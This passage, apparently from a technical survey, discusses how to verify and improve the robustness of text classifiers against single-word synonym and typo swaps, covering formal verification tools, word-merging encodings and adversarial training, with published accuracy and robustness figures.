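This goal suits a user who already ignores uncertain predictions, and the published flips give a rough idea of the confidence thresholds needed. Replacing "old" with "longtime" took the ordinary LSTM from 94% negative to 94% positive, so its threshold would have to be above 94%. The published examples for the robustly trained convolutional network all have confidences of 66% or less, although a search for more confident flips might find some.

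SO-Beam isn't designed to look for confident flips because it stops at the first flip. If it kept minimizing its loss, it would favor flips in which both predictions are confident. The most confident flip would give a lower limit for the threshold, but only a proof could give an upper limit. In VHAGaR, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verification program, an attack raises the lower limit and an optimization program narrows the gap. One experiment tested how confident a small network had to be that a digit was a 2 before a black square could no longer change its prediction to a 3. The two limits met within three hours.

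Trying the change on sampled images, by contrast, gave a threshold only a third as high. Across the experiments, VHAGaR's lower limits were on average 9.2 times as high as those from images in a dataset and 25.6 times as high as those from random inputs, so the dataset images missed the most confident errors. But VHAGaR considers every possible image, including meaningless noise, so some of those errors may be on inputs that no user would submit. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that excluding such inputs would require a formal description of meaningful ones, which usually doesn't exist. Second-order tests for text also lack such a description and use a language model as a rough substitute.

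### How large a network a proof can cover

Proving any of these properties is harder than certifying one sentence, because both inputs can vary. Katz and colleagues therefore give their solver two copies of the network, one for each input. Each ReLU is either on or off, so n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The solver can prove that many ReLUs never change state when the input stays close to a fixed point, but far fewer when the input can vary over a large region. In 2017, their program could check robustness around single points for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

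*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that existing proofs of confidence-based global robustness are still limited to networks with tens of neurons, while proofs around single inputs can handle thousands. It proposes a faster method.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, worked on a version of the bounded-change goal with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. Their program, SABRE, calculates limits on the difference between the two copies at each neuron. If the limits are too loose to settle the problem, it picks a neuron and treats a positive and a negative difference as separate cases, then repeats this until it has settled every case or runs out of time. Together with the simpler method it runs first, SABRE settled 319 of 817 problems, with between 7 minutes and 2 hours allowed for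 each. The share it settled ranged from 85 of 156 for one of the two handwritten-digit networks to 33 of 158 for color photographs in CIFAR-10.

The image problems were global only in a limited sense, since both images had to be close to a given one. In the widest setting, each pixel could move up to 12/256 of its range from the original, and the two images could differ from each other by up to 3/256 at each pixel. This is very similar to second-order robustness, because the first limit defines a neighborhood around a given image and the second defines a smaller change that may start anywhere in it. However, the program limits the change in score and doesn't check whether the label flips.

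Tracking differences would be especially useful for text. If any word in the neighborhood may change, "good" can become "terrible", and the range of possible scores will include scores for both labels, so interval bounds on the score would prove nothing. But the effect of one swap can stay small even when the score varies widely, as in the linear example.

The bag-of-words classifier would be a sensible first target. It averages the word vectors, so in a sentence of n words, replacing p₁ with p₂ always moves the average by the same amount, (v(p₂) − v(p₁))/n, where v(w) is the vector for the word w. In the 2021 experiment, the average then went through a single layer of 100 units, or 200 for the two copies. The convolutional network is harder because it applies its 100 units at every position in the sentence. BERT-base has tens of thousands of units per position, which makes it far too large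 to be a feasible target.

### Giving groups of words the same code

Merging words, so that they share the same code, makes such proofs unnecessary because the classifier can't treat them differently. However, it is hard to decide when to stop merging words.

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) goes through the vocabulary and looks up each word's synonyms in the counter-fitted vectors. If any of them already have a code, the word takes the code of the closest one. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code. The method then gives this code to any synonyms that don't have one yet. A classifier with ordinary training receives the codes instead of the words. Two settings, the maximum distance between synonyms and the number of synonyms per word, limit how far each group of words that share a code can spread.

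Merging synonyms into groups this way still separates some listed pairs. If a word has synonyms in two groups, it joins only one of them, and swapping it with a synonym from the other group can still flip a label. A second-order search would tend to find these pairs, because it picks the swap whose two words score most differently on their own, and words in the same group score the same.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, measured the accuracy lost by merging words, although they were defending against typing errors. In each word of a sentence, an attacker could insert, delete or replace one letter or swap two adjacent ones, but couldn't change the first or last letter. These rules allow more than 431 million versions of even "the movie was miserable".

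Words that share a possible misspelling cause the same kind of chain as synonyms. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt", for example, so a program that sees it can't tell which word the writer meant. The simplest solution gives one code to all words that such links connect, directly or through other words. Jones and colleagues also tried a compromise between two aims:

- *Stability* means that a word's misspellings lead to as few different codes as possible.
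- *Fidelity* means that the codes still distinguish the words well enough for the classifier to do its job.

The compromise starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most improves a weighted sum of the two aims, until no merger improves it. For two words with frequencies a and b, the formula for lost fidelity works out to 2ab/(a + b). Merging two words that each make up 1% of the text loses 1% of fidelity. If one makes up 1% and the other 0.001%, the loss is about 0.002%. The method therefore readily merges a rare word into a common one but tends to keep two common words apart. Each group's most frequent word becomes its code, and BERT then trains on the coded sentences as usual.

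| Classifier | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 with worst typos | Average accuracy on six tasks | Six tasks with worst typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no codes | 93.8% | at most 8.7% | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT, all linked words merged | 80.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT, compromise | 83.1% | 80.7% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The figures for worst typos in the last two rows are nearly exact because most sentences have so few possible codings that a program can try them all. For 66% of the SST-2 test sentences, the compromise gives every misspelled version the same coding. The figures in the first row are upper limits because Jones and colleagues had to use an attack there.

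This protection extends beyond the test set, because if all the misspellings of a word share its code, misspelling it can't change the label of any sentence. The protection lowers BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by more than ten points, to about the level of the small networks in the 2021 experiment.

Merging synonyms might do less harm than merging unrelated words like "at" and "abet", because true synonyms mean nearly the same thing. Jones and colleagues write that their framework extends easily to synonyms, but they don't test this. Their fidelity formula would need to change, because it treats all words as equally different. It would heavily penalize merging "film" and "movie", which are both common in reviews, but barely penalize merging a rare insult with a common word of praise. The paper also mentions word vectors as an alternative. With counter-fitted vectors, the penalty would be ab/(a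 + b) times the squared distance between the two words, so it would be small for close synonyms and large for opposites.

Some words are interchangeable only in certain contexts, and one code per word can't allow for this. "Young" and "juvenile" might share a code in a medical report but not in a film review. Codes that depend on the surrounding words would solve this, but editing a nearby word could then change the code, and the guarantee would no longer hold for every sentence.

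### Training on single-word changes

Another approach trains the classifier on altered sentences without changing its vocabulary. *Single Word Change is All You Need* tests SP-Defense, a method of this kind that continues training an existing classifier for 20,000 batches. In half of each batch, it uses gradients to find the one-word replacement that should most reduce the score for the correct label, then trains the classifier to give that label to the altered sentence. For the other half, it chooses randomly among unedited sentences, sentences with a random replacement, and sentences with a word that is much more common in another class.

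These are the results for BERT-base. The robustness score ρ is the share of sentence–word pairs that don't produce a flip, and SP-Attack is the single-word attack described earlier.

| Dataset | ρ on training sentences | ρ on test sentences | SP-Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG (news) | 91.5% → 97.4% | 90.1% → 94.1% | 82.7% → 33.7% | 93.7% → 94.3% |
| MR (film reviews) | 86.4% → 99.8% | 77.2% → 83.1% | 93.5% → 61.8% | 87.7% → 87.5% |
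| SST-2 | 74.7% → 90.0% | 76.6% → 80.5% | 82.1% → 68.8% | 80.6% → 79.3% |
| Hate speech | 72.6% → 96.6% | 71.4% → 92.5% | 92.1% → 64.4% | 94.5% → 93.7% |

SP-Defense hardly changed accuracy, so it reduces it much less than merging words does. But on the MR film reviews, most of the improvement was limited to sentences the classifier had trained on. The share of pairs that flip fell from 13.6% to 0.2% on training sentences, but only from 22.8% to 16.9%, or by about a quarter, on test sentences. On hate speech, SP-Defense removed about three quarters of the flips on test sentences, so a large gap between training and test sentences isn't inevitable. The paper doesn't explain why the two datasets differ.

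Random replacements alone, with the same amount of extra training, raised ρ on the MR test reviews to 80.7%, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. The gradients seem to matter more against an attack, since random replacements lowered SP-Attack's success rate only to 84.2%.

Even the test results don't show that the classifier became better at recognizing synonyms. SP-Defense doesn't check whether a replacement preserves meaning, so it could change "a good film" to "a terrible film" and still train the classifier to call it positive. A ρ of 99.8% means that almost no word in the vocabulary, not even "terrible", flips a training review. This is wrong for short reviews that depend on one word. Accuracy on unedited reviews might not reveal the problem, because those reviews don't come in pairs that differ by one decisive word.

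Making flips rarer doesn't always stop an attack. For DistilBERT on the MR reviews, SP-Defense raised ρ on test sentences to 79.6%, but SP-Attack succeeded about 73% of the time both before and after. A second-order search would probably be even less affected, because it covers a whole neighborhood.

### Training on the vulnerable sentences

The most direct remedy would be to find vulnerable sentences near the training data and teach the classifier to give each one the same label before and after the word swap. Zhang and colleagues call research on such defenses essential but didn't train one, and nobody else appears to have published one.

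Their experiment on gender bias comes closest to testing this. They added a copy of the training data with male and female words exchanged and trained a new LSTM on the result. Its accuracy was 82.45%, compared with 82.9% for the original model, and swapping gender words in the generated neighbors had a smaller average effect. Training on swapped versions of known sentences can therefore affect new sentences. But a smaller average shift doesn't rule out large shifts in a few sentences, which a second-order search is meant to find.

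Training on vulnerable sentences would have one practical advantage over ordinary adversarial training, which needs to know the correct label of each altered sentence. A generated neighbor has no human label, but training could still penalize any difference between its two scores:

ordinary loss on labeled sentences + λ × average of (s(x ⊕ p) − s(x))² over generated sentences x.

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The ordinary loss is still necessary, because a classifier that gave every sentence the same score would incur no penalty. The swaps would also need checking first, because otherwise the penalty would push the classifier to treat every link in the chain from "good" to "bad" as harmless.

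Searching near every training sentence would be slow but possible. SO-Beam took 1.9 seconds per sentence on the ordinary LSTM, so one pass through the 67,349 training entries of SST-2 would take about 36 hours. The vulnerable sentences change as the classifier learns, so one pass wouldn't be enough. Each search would take under three hours if it covered only 5,000 random entries, and penalizing randomly generated neighbors between searches would take much less time.

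The gap between training and test results for SP-Defense suggests that the final search should start from new sentences, include some swaps not used in training, and generate neighbors with a different language model. Otherwise, the classifier might pass by learning the patterns of one generator. The evaluation should also report how often the label changes when replacing a word with its opposite reverses a sentence's meaning. If robust training lowers that rate, the classifier has become less sensitive to changes in meaning as well as to synonym swaps.
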